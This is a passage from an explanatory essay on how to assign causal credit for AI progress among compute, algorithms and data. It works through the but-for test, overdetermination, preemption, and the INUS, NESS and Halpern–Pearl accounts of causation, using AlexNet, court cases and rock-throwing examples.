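# Assigning credit for technological and AI progress when several causes were each enough

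## The but-for test and the inputs to technical progress

Causal attribution means saying which factors produced an outcome and how much each mattered. In artificial intelligence (AI), it usually begins by asking whether an advance would have happened without a particular factor. For example, would today's language models exist if computing power had stopped growing in 2010, or if nobody had invented the transformer, the neural network design on which nearly all of them rest? People tend to take "no" as proof that the factor caused the advance, and "yes" as proof that it did not. The second inference fails whenever something else would have produced the advance in that factor's absence.

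People reason this way about the rise of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large sets of examples. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered a network called AlexNet in an image-recognition contest. AlexNet put the right label among its five guesses 85% of the time, ten percentage points better than the previous year's winner. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a newsletter history of the period, traces the result to three ingredients: a type of network Yann LeCun developed about 20 years earlier to read handwritten digits; ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures from Fei-Fei Li's group; and graphics chips from Nvidia, with the CUDA software that let them do work other than graphics. On this account, AlexNet would have failed if either the pictures or the chips had been missing.

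There is decent evidence that AlexNet needed a neural network, fast chips and a large collection of pictures. LeCun's 1998 network had 60,000 adjustable parameters and AlexNet had 60 million, but their designs otherwise differed little. No chip of the early 1990s could have trained the larger network, and nobody had collected enough pictures for it. Contestants in the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet competitions had the pictures, but the winners used an older statistical method and barely improved on existing work. The evidence is weaker that the boom after AlexNet needed all three. Geoffrey Hinton's group, which built AlexNet, had already trained a speech-recognition network on Nvidia chips in 2009, without ImageNet, and the quality of the results surprised Hinton, so deep learning might have taken off through speech instead.

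### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, a factor counts as a cause if the outcome would not have happened but for that factor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal law and tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs). The test is appealing because it identifies whether an act made any difference to what happened.

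The but-for test compares what happened with a counterfactual, an imagined history in which one factor is absent or changed. In *Bostock v. Clayton Cty*, a 2020 judgment on workplace discrimination, the US Supreme Court summarized the procedure: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." The court added that an event often has several but-for causes. If two cars collide because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn, each lapse is a but-for cause.

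The but-for test checks whether a factor was necessary, meaning that the outcome could not have come about without it. A factor is sufficient if its presence guarantees the outcome, and people often confuse the two when they talk about causes. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) uses the example of a light switch. Flicking the switch turns on the light only if the circuit has power, the wiring is good and the bulb works. People still call the switch the cause because it is usually the last thing to change, and they think of the bulb only when it burns out. People can make the same mistake about AlexNet by treating CUDA and ImageNet as the whole explanation because they arrived in 2006 and 2009, long after the network design.

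Rothman and Greenland define a cause as something that was necessary for the outcome at the moment it occurred, given that other conditions are fixed. They define a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions that together make the outcome inevitable. Flipping a light switch is therefore a cause of the light coming on, but it is a sufficient cause only in combination with the power, wiring and bulb.

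The but-for test alone counts too many things as causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that oxygen in the air over England and timber in Scotland were probably both necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada, yet few people would call either a cause. In practice, people treat some conditions as fixed background and ask only about the things that changed.

### Compute, algorithms and data

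The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names three inputs to progress at the frontier of AI: compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one arithmetic operation on two numbers, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Algorithms are the design of the network and the procedure that trains it. Data are the text, images and artificially generated examples from which the system learns, and both their amount and quality matter.

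Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, algorithmic efficiency roughly two- to sixfold, and training datasets about 2.5-fold. These figures can't be used to rank the three inputs because they are in different units. The data figure counts data points but doesn't measure how much they improve a model. A larger dataset also takes more compute to train on, so the compute figure already includes part of the growth in data.

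Effective compute gives the inputs a common unit. The idea is to express every improvement as the extra compute that would have had the same benefit. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from a research group that tracks trends in the field, gives the formula:

effective compute = efficiency gain × physical compute

If a new training method reaches the same capability with a tenth of the compute, the efficiency gain is tenfold. A laboratory that adopts the method and also buys ten times the compute raises its effective compute a hundredfold. In a real example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than its older GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although both models used the same amount of training compute. The difference must come from better algorithms or better data.

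It is harder to say whether better algorithms or better data was responsible, because most estimates of "algorithmic progress" include any improvement in what a given amount of compute achieves, even if it came from better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge objects to this and argues that forecasters should model compute, algorithms and data separately. Millidge argues from experience and gives no detailed evidence for the size of data's share. The distinction is still useful, because someone who imagines history "without algorithmic progress" may unknowingly remove the better data too, and will then credit algorithms with the gains from both.

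A system with no compute can't calculate anything, and one with no data learns nothing from training, however good its other inputs are. So if the counterfactual scenario removes an input entirely, all three inputs are necessary for every advance in the history of machine learning. That is true but uninformative, like the point about oxygen and the Armada. A useful claim is about increases in an input, so "compute was enough" has to mean that the growth in compute was enough, given the algorithms and data people already had.

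### A three-factor example

Suppose that over some period compute grows tenfold, better algorithms bring a tenfold efficiency gain, and better data bring another tenfold gain. Effective compute rises by a factor of 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000. Some advance, say the first model that translates novels well, arrives once effective compute has risen by a certain amount. To apply the but-for test, we return one factor to its starting level, leave the other two alone, and check whether the remaining hundredfold rise is still enough for the advance.

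| Rise that the advance needs | One factor put back (hundredfold rise left) | Two factors put back (tenfold rise left) | But-for credit for each factor | Sum of the credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold | No advance | No advance | 100% | 300% |
| Hundredfold | Advance | No advance | 0% | 0% |
| Tenfold | Advance | Advance | 0% | 0% |

When an advance needs the full thousandfold rise, all three factors are necessary, and removing any one of them would have prevented the advance. The but-for test therefore gives each factor 100% of the credit. The total is 300% because these shares overlap, not because the arithmetic is wrong.

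Epidemiologists are used to causal shares that add up to more than 100%. Rothman and Greenland give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer: 1 case per 100,000 person-years among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke, and 12 among those who do both. Among people who do both, removing smoking would lower the rate from 12 to 3, so smoking accounts for 75% of the cases. Removing alcohol would lower it from 12 to 4, so alcohol accounts for 67% of the same cases. Some cases needed both causes, and the calculation counts them twice. With more causes, the total "has no upper limit".

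In that example, smoking raises the risk fourfold, drinking threefold, and the two together twelvefold, so the effects multiply, just as the three factors do. The overlap therefore doesn't depend on a threshold. It also appears when effective compute is considered alone, without the advance. Returning any one factor to its starting level cuts effective compute from a thousand times its starting level to a hundred times. That is a 90% loss for each factor, and the three losses sum to 270%.

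A paper from the US National Institutes of Health in the 1970s proposed that exposures at work might account for as much as 40% of cancer. Some critics added up the percentages for other causes, such as smoking, diet and alcohol, and concluded that far less than 40% remained. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious because it assumes that each case has only one cause. Likewise, if compute accounts for 60% of some gain in AI by the but-for test, algorithms may still account for more than 40%.

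The but-for test does worse in the lower two rows of the table. The advance still happens if any one factor is returned to its earlier level, so the test gives no credit to compute, algorithms or data. But the advance does not happen if all three are returned to their earlier levels, so the factors pass the test as a group even though each fails it alone. Something plainly caused the advance, but applying the test to one factor at a time cannot identify it.

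Courts faced this problem long ago. If two fires join and burn down a house that either could have burned down alone, neither fire was necessary, so neither was a cause under the but-for test. That conclusion has seemed absurd to judges, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The tenfold row has the same structure, but with three sufficient causes instead of two.

In the hundredfold row, no factor is necessary and none is sufficient by itself, but any two together are sufficient. The UK Supreme Court dealt with a large-scale version of this problem in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021). Businesses had insurance against losses from an outbreak of disease nearby, typically within 25 miles, and they lost money when the government imposed restrictions over COVID-19. The insurers argued that one event causes another only if the second would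 not have happened but for the first. The court rejected this argument and held that every case of the disease in the country up to the date of a restriction was an equally effective cause of that restriction, although no single case was necessary or sufficient for it.

The but-for test fails when several sufficient causes are all at work, which philosophers call overdetermination, and when one cause acts first and prevents a backup from acting, which they call preemption. In both cases, as *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) notes, the test fails because changing any one candidate cause leaves the outcome the same. Gatto and Campbell (2010) argue in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* that some redundancy is always present among the causes of disease, and that it can make a true cause appear not to be one.

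The example assumes that the three factors multiply independently, so the gain from better algorithms stays at tenfold whatever happens to compute. In practice, the gain may depend on how much compute is used. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design for text. In Epoch AI's account of the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

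Suppose the algorithms give a tenfold gain at the new level of compute but only a fivefold gain at the old one. If compute returns to its old level, algorithms and data together raise effective compute only fiftyfold (5 × 10), and an advance that needs a hundredfold rise no longer happens. The advance still happens if either algorithms or data return to their old level instead. Compute therefore gets 100% of the credit, and the other two get none. Because the credits sum to 100%, the result looks sounder than it is, even though the better algorithms supplied as large a gain as before.

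### Four questions that people run together

Someone who says that compute drove an advance could be answering any of four questions. The questions are easiest to tell apart in the original example, where the gains are independent and the advance needs a hundredfold rise.

Presumably all three factors caused the advance, since they played identical parts and together made the difference. Reaching that conclusion requires an account of causation that does not depend on removing one factor at a time. Epidemiologists keep two models for this reason. *Unraveling Causality*, a review of their methods, explains that the counterfactual model starts from a cause and traces its effects, while the sufficient-cause model starts from an effect and looks for its causes.

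Giving each factor a third of the credit looks fair here, but only because the factors are interchangeable. Without that symmetry, it is not obvious that each factor has a definite share. Rothman and Greenland describe a breed of fowl that develops yellow shanks only if it has certain genes and eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds will think the trait is genetic, because only one breed shows it. A farmer who keeps only the susceptible breed and varies the corn will think the trait comes from diet. Both are right about what explains the differences on their own farms, but neither has measured how much of the yellow comes from genes. Comparisons between AI companies can mislead in the same way. Among companies with equal compute, differences in results will reflect algorithms and data. Among companies that train on the same data with the same published methods,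 they will reflect compute.

Causal contribution settles only part of the question of who deserves credit or blame. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, was not thinking of neural networks when the company created CUDA, and Li was not thinking of them when she began work on ImageNet. Hinton had spent decades promoting them against near-universal scepticism. Even if AlexNet needed all three people equally, they may have earned different kinds of credit for what followed. The law also separates causation from responsibility. After finding that an act was a factual cause of some harm, a court still asks whether the harm was foreseeable or the connection too remote.

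Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, warns against using an estimate of what a factor caused to predict what would happen if someone changed it now. The attributable fraction is the share of a population's disease risk in excess of what it would be if everyone had the same risk as the unexposed. People read it both as the share of disease that the exposure caused and as the share that would disappear if the exposure did. Levine argues that the second reading means nothing until someone specifies an intervention. Eliminating obesity through diet and exercise would not change the death rate in the same way as eliminating it through liposuction. The effect of cutting compute likewise depends on how it is cut. A shortage of electricity might slow everyone down, whereas a legal cap on the size of training runs might push researchers to look harder for efficient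 methods.

Past credit is also a poor guide to which factor will matter next. Suppose the next advance needs effective compute at ten thousand times its original level. The three factors have already raised it a thousandfold, so another tenfold gain from any one of them would be enough. If only compute grows, it will be a but-for cause of that advance, although it was not a but-for cause of the previous one.

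## Overdetermination, preemption and the tests that handle them

In the courts' example of two fires that merge and burn down a house, both fires do the burning. Suppose instead that Suzy and Billy each throw a rock accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock alone shatters the bottle, because it arrives first, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. The but-for test doesn't distinguish these cases. It rejects Suzy's throw as a cause because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway, just as it rejects each of the fires.

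### Fires, rocks and backups

The stories all involve what the philosopher David Lewis called redundant causes. In his 1986 postscripts to *Causation*, two events are redundant causes of an outcome if both happened, either alone would still have led to the outcome, and the outcome would not have happened without at least one of them. Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, sorts redundant causes by whether they play equal parts. In overdetermination they do, like the merged fires. In preemption only one produces the outcome, as Suzy's throw did, and the other is a backup.

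Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025), in *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System*, trace the usual distinction between early and late preemption to when the backup cause drops out. In early preemption, something stops the backup before the outcome occurs. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, repeats a standard example in which a trainee assassin shoots the victim, so a supervisor who would have fired if the trainee had lost nerve never does. In late preemption, the outcome itself stops the backup. For example, Billy's rock is still in the air when another rock breaks the bottle. Similarly, if two fires approach a house separately and one burns it down just before the other arrives, the first preempts the second. If they had arrived together, and each was enough to destroy the house, this would be overdetermination.

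When causes are jointly necessary, none of them is redundant. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes a forest that burns after an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes a tree. The match and the lightning overdetermined the fire if either would have been enough to start it. If the fire needed both, each passes the but-for test. The thousandfold row of the three-factor example is also a case of joint necessity.

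The tenfold row is overdetermination. The hundredfold row doesn't quite fit the definition, because the redundancy there lies among overlapping pairs of factors.

### "Someone else would have invented it"

Suppose that one laboratory publishes a new training method in March, and that a rival would have published the same method in September. People who say that someone else would have invented it usually have a case like this in mind, which is called preemption. The preemption is late if the rival gives up after reading the March paper, and early if the rival had already dropped the project in January because it heard the other laboratory was ahead. Either way, the method people went on to use came from the laboratory that published it, and the rival's work contributed nothing to it. The inventor still caused the result despite having a capable rival, just as Suzy's rock broke the bottle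 even though Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

When several inputs increase, often none of them is just a backup for the others. Imagine a training run that uses ten times the compute, plus a better algorithm and better data that are each worth another tenfold gain. The run produces an advance, and any one of these gains would have been enough to produce it. All three were in use throughout, so this is true overdetermination. But if the laboratory had bought the compute first and achieved the advance with that alone, the better algorithm and data would have been backups. Annual growth rates for compute, algorithms and data can't distinguish these histories, because they don't show which improvements went into the system that first achieved the advance.

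Overdetermination should be common wherever people use more of an input than an outcome needs. When a sledgehammer flattens a chestnut, half of its head would have been enough, so each half was sufficient, and it is no coincidence that they arrived together. Schaffer takes this example from the philosopher J. L. Mackie and uses it to answer Jaegwon Kim. Kim, also a philosopher, thought overdetermination severely improbable, since two rocks would strike a window at the same instant only through a conspiracy or a fluke. Similarly, if half of the chips in a large computing cluster would have been enough for some advance, each half was sufficient without the other.

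### Lewis's chains of dependence

Lewis's original 1973 theory extends the but-for test by applying it in steps. An event depends on an earlier one if both happened and the later one would not have happened without the earlier. One event causes another if a chain of such dependences leads from the first to the second, even if the second would have happened without the first.

In the assassins example, this is enough to make the trainee's shot a cause of the death. The victim would have died even if the trainee had not fired, so the death does not depend directly on the shot. But once the trainee has fired, the supervisor has no reason to shoot, so the victim would have lived if the bullet had vanished in mid-air. The death therefore depends on the bullet's flight, and the flight depends on the trainee's shot. This works because Lewis holds the past fixed when he imagines the bullet away,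 rather than reasoning backwards to a trainee who never fired and a supervisor who stepped in.

By the same reasoning, the laboratory whose rival dropped out in January gets credit. Nobody else was working on the method by February, so the method's publication in March depended on the laboratory's February results, which in turn depended on its decision to start the project.

The chain of dependence breaks in late preemption because Billy's rock is in the air until the bottle shatters, so removing Suzy's rock at any point after her throw would not have saved the bottle. The chain also breaks in overdetermination. In the tenfold and hundredfold rows, the advance does not depend on any one of the three gains, and no intermediate step restores the dependence unless one describes the steps very finely.

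Lewis did not regard every such case as a failure. In the postscripts he held that a theory must agree with common sense where common sense is firm. Where it is unclear, he would accept the verdict of whichever theory did best on the clear cases, and he called the unclear ones "spoils to the victor". He had left all redundant causation in that category except preemption with chains of dependence. This policy seems fair for overdetermination, since people disagree about it, but it is a poor one for Suzy's case, on which they hardly disagree.

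According to *David Lewis's awkward cases of redundant causation*, such cases led Lewis to add the idea of quasi-dependence in 1986. A shattering quasi-depends on a throw if the two form a process that would show ordinary dependence in most of its exact duplicates elsewhere. Suzy's throw counts as a cause because, apart from its surroundings, it is just like thousands of throws made with no Billy nearby. When two rocks strike a window together, each belongs to such a process, and Schaffer notes that quasi-dependence therefore makes each a cause. The idea is harder to apply to a training run because compute, algorithms and data, unlike rocks on separate paths to a window, act through the same calculations, so no process belongs to compute alone.

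Preemption led Lewis to revise his theory again, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* describes this later version as fairly radical. In *Causation as Influence* (2004), Lewis conceded that the simplest counterfactual analysis fails whenever causes are redundant. He proposed analyzing causation in terms of influence, that is, whether changes in how or when the cause happened would have changed how or when the effect did.

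### Causes as parts of sufficient conditions

Mackie had taken another route in 1965. He did not ask what would have happened without a factor. He asked what part it played in a set of conditions that guaranteed the outcome. Suppose that a short circuit starts a house fire. Mackie's analysis has four steps:

1. The short circuit was insufficient, because it could not have started the fire without flammable material nearby.
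2. It was a necessary part of the combination, because the flammable material would not have caught fire by itself.
3. The combination was sufficient for the fire.
4. The combination was unnecessary, because arson or lightning could have burned the house down instead.

The short circuit was thus an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition for the fire. It was necessary to the combination, but the house might well have burned without it, so a factor can be an INUS condition and still fail the but-for test.

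In the tenfold row, the growth in compute is an INUS condition. It was enough to produce the advance only together with the starting level of algorithms and data and a laboratory that made the attempt, and these were not enough without it. The same is true of algorithms and of data. In the hundredfold row, any two of the three factors form a sufficient combination that fails if either is missing, so all three are again INUS conditions.

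The rock-throwing example shows that the INUS condition is too broad. With a bottle in range, an accurate throw by either Suzy or Billy guarantees a shattered bottle, so both throws are INUS conditions, although Billy's broke nothing. Mackie also had a stricter requirement, which Schaffer calls non-redundancy. To meet it, a factor must be part of every minimal sufficient condition that was actually present. This excludes Billy's throw, because Suzy's belongs to a sufficient condition that doesn't include his. But it also excludes Suzy's throw for the same reason, along with each of the three factors in both the tenfold and the hundredfold rows.

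### The NESS test and the law

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed a similar idea for the law, and the legal scholar Richard Wright later refined it and named it the NESS test. Dyrkolbotn's *A scalable approach to causal responsibility* gives the usual wording: one thing is a cause of another if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Under this test, a factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and together guaranteed the outcome, and the rest of the set would not have guaranteed it alone.

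With the merged fires, one suitable set contains the first fire and a house that can burn, but not the second fire. Without the first fire, the rest of the set doesn't guarantee that the house burns, so the first fire is a cause. The same argument shows that the second fire is also a cause. This works because the set can leave out the redundant factor without anyone having to imagine a world without it.

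American law has reached the same result by a special rule. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, if each of several acts would have been a but-for cause of the same harm at the same time without the others, each is a factual cause. The words "at the same time" exclude a fire that would have reached the house only after it had burned down.

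Read literally, that rule covers the tenfold row but not the hundredfold row, where no factor would have been enough alone. The NESS test covers both. In the hundredfold row, compute and algorithms are enough together, and compute is a necessary part of that pair. Each of the other factors is also a necessary part of a sufficient pair.

Courts have sometimes gone as far. Dyrkolbotn describes *South Coast Framing v. WCAB*, a 2015 workers' compensation case in the Supreme Court of California about a man who died with several drugs in his body. Two of the drugs were not but-for causes of his death, but each would have been one under some other combination of doses, and the court accepted this as enough. In *Sanders v. American Body Armor* (1995), a protective vest failed, but another bullet would have killed the wearer anyway, so the failure was not a but-for cause. It would have been one if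 that other bullet had not been fired, and a Florida court treated it as a factual cause.

In preemption cases, Wright requires the sufficient set to include whatever the process needed to run to completion. Otherwise, "Billy threw accurately at a bottle in range" would look like a sufficient set that actually held, which would make Billy's throw a cause. Billy's rock needed an intact bottle, but the bottle was already broken when the rock arrived. Lawyers make the same distinction when someone who worked with asbestos and also smoked dies of lung cancer. As Dyrkolbotn explains, asbestos did not contribute if smoking caused the cancer through a different process, however dangerous the asbestos was.

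Computer scientists have made this precise by applying the test to each link in a causal chain. In Lee and Bareinboim's version (*Productive Actual Causation*, 2026), each event in the chain must be a necessary element of a set that suffices for the next. Suzy's throw suffices for her rock to hit the bottle, and the hit suffices for the bottle to shatter. Billy's chain stops after his throw because his rock never hit the bottle.

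### The Halpern–Pearl definitions

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl returned to counterfactuals, but with an explicit model of how each event depends on others. The rocks need five variables, each of them true or false: whether Suzy throws, whether Billy throws, whether Suzy's rock hits, whether Billy's rock hits, and whether the bottle shatters. Three equations connect them:

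Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = Billy throws **and not** Suzy hits

Bottle shatters = Suzy hits **or** Billy hits

To imagine a change, one replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and works out the consequences. The definition has three versions, each with three conditions. The supposed cause and the outcome must both have happened. The outcome must pass a but-for test, possibly with some other variables held at chosen values. The cause must contain nothing superfluous, so "dropping a match and sneezing" does not count as a cause of a forest fire. The versions differ only in which values the but-for test allows for the other variables.

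The original definition, from 2001, allowed variables to be set to values they never had, subject to a check that the cause still sufficed for the outcome, but the check was too weak. Halpern recalls a counterexample in which one man loads a second man's gun, the second man does not shoot, and a third man loads and fires his own gun and kills a prisoner. If the second man had fired and the third had not, the prisoner's death would have depended on the first man loading the gun. The original definition therefore counted loading the unused gun as a cause of the death, even though it played no part in it.

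Halpern and Pearl (2005) closed this gap in *Causes and Explanations*. Under their updated definition, a cause must still suffice for the effect when only some of the imagined changes are made and other variables return to their actual values. Suppose the third man does not fire and the second, as in the actual case, does not fire either. The prisoner lives, so loading the unused gun no longer counts as a cause.

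The updated definition gives the expected answer about the rocks. If Billy had not thrown, the bottle would shatter if Suzy threw and survive if she didn't, so her throw is a cause. The same argument fails for Billy. If Suzy had not thrown and "Billy hits" is held at its actual value of false, the bottle survives even when Billy throws, so his throw does not suffice.

Halpern's modified definition of 2015 is simpler. It lets us hold variables fixed only at the values they actually had. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) summarize the idea by saying that something is a cause if it is a but-for cause conditional on some true fact. In Suzy's case, the true fact is that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove her throw, the bottle survives. No true fact makes Billy's throw a but-for cause in this way, because Suzy's rock did hit the bottle.

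The two definitions give different results for the three-factor example. In the hundredfold row, the updated definition lets us suppose that algorithms had not improved. Data then supply a tenfold gain, and the growth in compute raises it to the required hundredfold. In the tenfold row, we can suppose that neither algorithms nor data had improved, so the tenfold gain depends on compute alone. By the same reasoning, every factor is a cause in both rows.

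The modified definition excludes these scenarios because algorithms and data did improve. With both held at their actual values, removing the compute gain still leaves a hundredfold rise, and the advance still happens. No single factor is a cause. But a group of factors can also be a cause if changing the whole group prevents the outcome and changing only part of it does not. In the tenfold row, the only such group is all three factors. In the hundredfold row, any two factors form one, so there are three overlapping causes. Each factor is therefore only part of a cause in both rows.

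The verdicts are as follows.

| Test | Suzy's throw | Billy's throw | One factor, tenfold row | One factor, hundredfold row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | No | No | No | No |
| Lewis's 1973 chains | No | No | No | No |
| INUS condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| INUS with non-redundancy | No | No | No | No |
| NESS, link by link | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Updated Halpern–Pearl | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
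| Modified Halpern–Pearl | Yes | No | Part of a cause (all three) | Part of a cause (any two) |

NESS and the updated definition agree on every case in the table, and a formal result explains why. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) gives conditions under which a version of the NESS test is equivalent to the Halpern–Pearl definition, and all the examples that Halpern and Pearl had discussed meet those conditions.

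One reason to prefer the modified definition comes from an election in which candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate, C, gets none. If eight of A's supporters had voted for C instead, A would still have won, 9 to 2 to 8, but one B supporter switching to C would then have produced a tie. Under the updated definition, that supporter's vote for B is therefore a cause of A's victory, which is absurd. The modified definition avoids this result because nobody in fact voted for C. Someone who credits a factor in AI because of an invented scenario risks a similar mistake.

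However, the modified definition is sensitive to how much detail the model includes. Halpern adds variables to the forest fire example that record whether the fire came about through the match only, the lightning only or both together. If we hold "match only" and "lightning only" at their actual value of false and take away the lightning, "both together" becomes false and the forest survives, so the lightning now counts as a cause. Adding such variables would also turn each factor in the tenfold row from part of a cause into a cause. Halpern regards this as reasonable, because someone who includes these variables cares how the fire came about. But two people who agree on every fact about an advance can then reach different verdicts if only one of them includes the mechanism in the model. Halpern also doubts that anyone could prove one definition right, and asks only that a definition be useful.

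### Is each factor a cause, or only all of them together?

The modified and updated definitions disagree on a question that had already divided philosophers. Schaffer calls the two positions individualism and collectivism. If two rocks shatter a window together, individualists hold that each throw was a cause, while collectivists hold that only the pair of throws was. Schaffer, an individualist, attributes collectivism to Mackie and to Lewis as of 1986, who both found common sense unclear on the question and used their theories to settle it.

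His main argument is that each throw does everything for which people need the idea of a cause. Someone who knows only that the first rock is on its way can predict that the window will shatter. The throw explains the shattering. If the vandal had thrown the rock harder, the window would have shattered more violently. And a judge would not be impressed by a vandal who pleaded that the other rock was enough. (Blame raises problems of its own, but it is hard to see how each vandal could be liable if neither throw did anything.)

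The argument applies quite well to the tenfold row. Anyone who knew that compute had grown tenfold, and that the advance needed a tenfold rise, could have predicted the advance without knowing about algorithms or data. The argument applies less well to the hundredfold row, where one can't predict the advance from growth in compute without also knowing that something else improved. I don't think this defeats the argument, since one also can't predict a fire from a struck match without knowing that there is oxygen.

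The philosopher D. H. Mellor defended collectivism by arguing that a cause must make its effect more likely. If the second rock is certain to break the window, the first can't make the breaking any more likely, so it is not a cause. Schaffer replies that preemption refutes this requirement. If a determined vandal with a weak arm throws at a window, and this stops a hesitant vandal with a strong arm from throwing, the window may be less likely to break. But if the weak throw does break it, that throw is plainly the cause. This seems right, and it removes Mellor's reason for denying that each rock is a cause, though it doesn't show that each rock is one.

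In *Indeterminacy in Causation*, Eric Swanson rejects the assumption that there must be an answer. In his example, two star players joined different teams, Al the Angels and Betty the Brewers, and both teams lost the championship. If the two had been teammates, their team would have won, but nothing settles which team that would have been. Their separation therefore made a difference to only one of the losses, and there is no fact about which one. Swanson concludes that it is indeterminate whether their separation was causally relevant to the Angels' loss, and likewise for the Brewers' loss, although it was certainly relevant to the fact that both teams lost. He extends this view to symmetric overdetermination. In the tenfold row, "compute caused the advance" would then be neither determinately true nor determinately false.

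More evidence about AI would not settle this dispute, because Schaffer, a collectivist and Swanson could agree on exactly what would have happened with any combination of the three gains and still disagree about whether compute was a cause. It is safer for a historian of technology to say that the three gains together produced the advance and that any one of them would have been enough.

### Switches

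Recent critics have challenged the Halpern–Pearl definitions, and some of their rivals, with cases in which an event changes only the route to an outcome that would have happened anyway. In one case, an engineer flips a railway switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives exactly when it would have otherwise. Most philosophers deny that flipping the switch caused the arrival. A laboratory's choice between two equally good suppliers of the same chips is much like the engineer's choice of track.

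Lee and Bareinboim use an electrical version in which a switch sends current through one of two circuits, either of which turns on a light. The modified definition lets us hold the second circuit at its actual value, which is off. If the switch is then moved away from the first circuit, neither circuit is live and the light goes out. The switch therefore counts as a cause of the light, even though the light would have come on whatever the switch's position. A version of the NESS test that Beckers proposed in 2021 gives the same result.

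Whether flipping the railway switch counts as a cause also depends on the choice of variables. Halpern finds that it is not a cause if the model records only which track the train takes, or whether each track is blocked, but that it is one if the model has separate variables for "the train went left" and "the train went right". To fix this, Halpern excludes scenarios that are less normal than what actually happened, such as a train that fails to go left when the switch points left.

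Lee and Bareinboim instead change the definition. Their but-for test lets us alter another variable only if removing the supposed cause would leave that variable unchanged. They also require that every intermediate step be a cause in its own right and that the alternative to the cause not meet the same conditions. The switch fails the test because moving it changes both circuits, which leaves no other variable to alter. Suzy's throw passes because Billy would have thrown whatever she did, so the test allows us to suppose that he did not.

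This repair has an awkward consequence in a very ordinary case where someone else would have invented the same thing. Suppose that the rival laboratory drops its project because the other laboratory has started one. Starting one project then turns the other off, just as the switch does with the circuits, and the method appears either way. Lee and Bareinboim acknowledge that early preemption of this kind has the structure of a switch, and that under their definition the preempting act is not a cause. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition does count it as a cause, because one can hold fixed the fact that the rival never published.

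Lee and Bareinboim offer two ways to restore the inventor's credit. The model can record whose method it was as well as whether a method existed, or it can treat the rival's withdrawal as a free choice that the inventor's project did not determine. The analyst has to decide whether to describe the history in either way, because the definition doesn't settle this.

Beckers gives reason to doubt that intuitions about such cases are firm. Holger Andreas and Mario Günther have proposed seven definitions of causation in a series of papers, and have often defended them by what they imply about switches and early preemption. They distinguished the two by the structure of the events in their earlier papers, and in later ones by whether the backup would have violated a norm, as a supervising assassin's shot would.

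Beckers replaces the assassins with surgeons. A trainee operates and saves a patient, while a supervisor stands ready to operate if the trainee loses nerve. The structure is the same, and the trainee surely saved the patient. The later definitions imply otherwise, because it would have been proper for the supervisor to operate. A competent rival laboratory is more like the supervisor than the second assassin. Beckers concludes that intuitions which their own defenders have revised can't serve as fixed data for choosing a definition.

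### Causes without amounts

Even when the tests agree, they only identify causes and don't measure how much each one contributed. Suppose that in the three-factor example compute grows a hundredfold, algorithms and data still bring tenfold gains each, and the advance needs only a tenfold rise. Compute's gain is now ten times as large as either of the others, but the results are the same as before. The NESS test and the updated definition count each factor as a cause, while the modified definition counts only the group of all three.

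The list of causes can also stay the same when the factors' importance changes. Under NESS and the updated definition, every factor is a cause in both the thousandfold row, where the advance would have failed if any one factor had been missing, and the tenfold row, where it would have succeeded with any two missing. The modified definition distinguishes the rows, because the smallest group that counts as a cause grows from one factor to three. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility turns a similar count into a number, but this requires a further rule, and the definition of a cause does not determine which one.

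## Whether it would have happened, or only when and how well

Every test of causation needs a description of the outcome, and whether a cause looks redundant can depend on that description. Nobody knows whether this is true, but suppose that if the Toronto team had not entered AlexNet in the 2012 image-recognition contest, another team would have won with a similar network in 2013. The Toronto team then fails the but-for test if the outcome is "a neural network wins the contest", because that would have happened anyway, but passes if the outcome is "a neural network wins the contest in 2012", because that would not have happened without AlexNet.

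Describing the outcome as "AlexNet wins in 2012" makes the team necessary by definition, because nobody else would have entered AlexNet. We therefore can't use that description to judge how much the team mattered. If we describe the outcome very loosely, as "neural networks eventually become useful", nobody gets any credit, because hardly anything one team did could have prevented it.

### Fragile events

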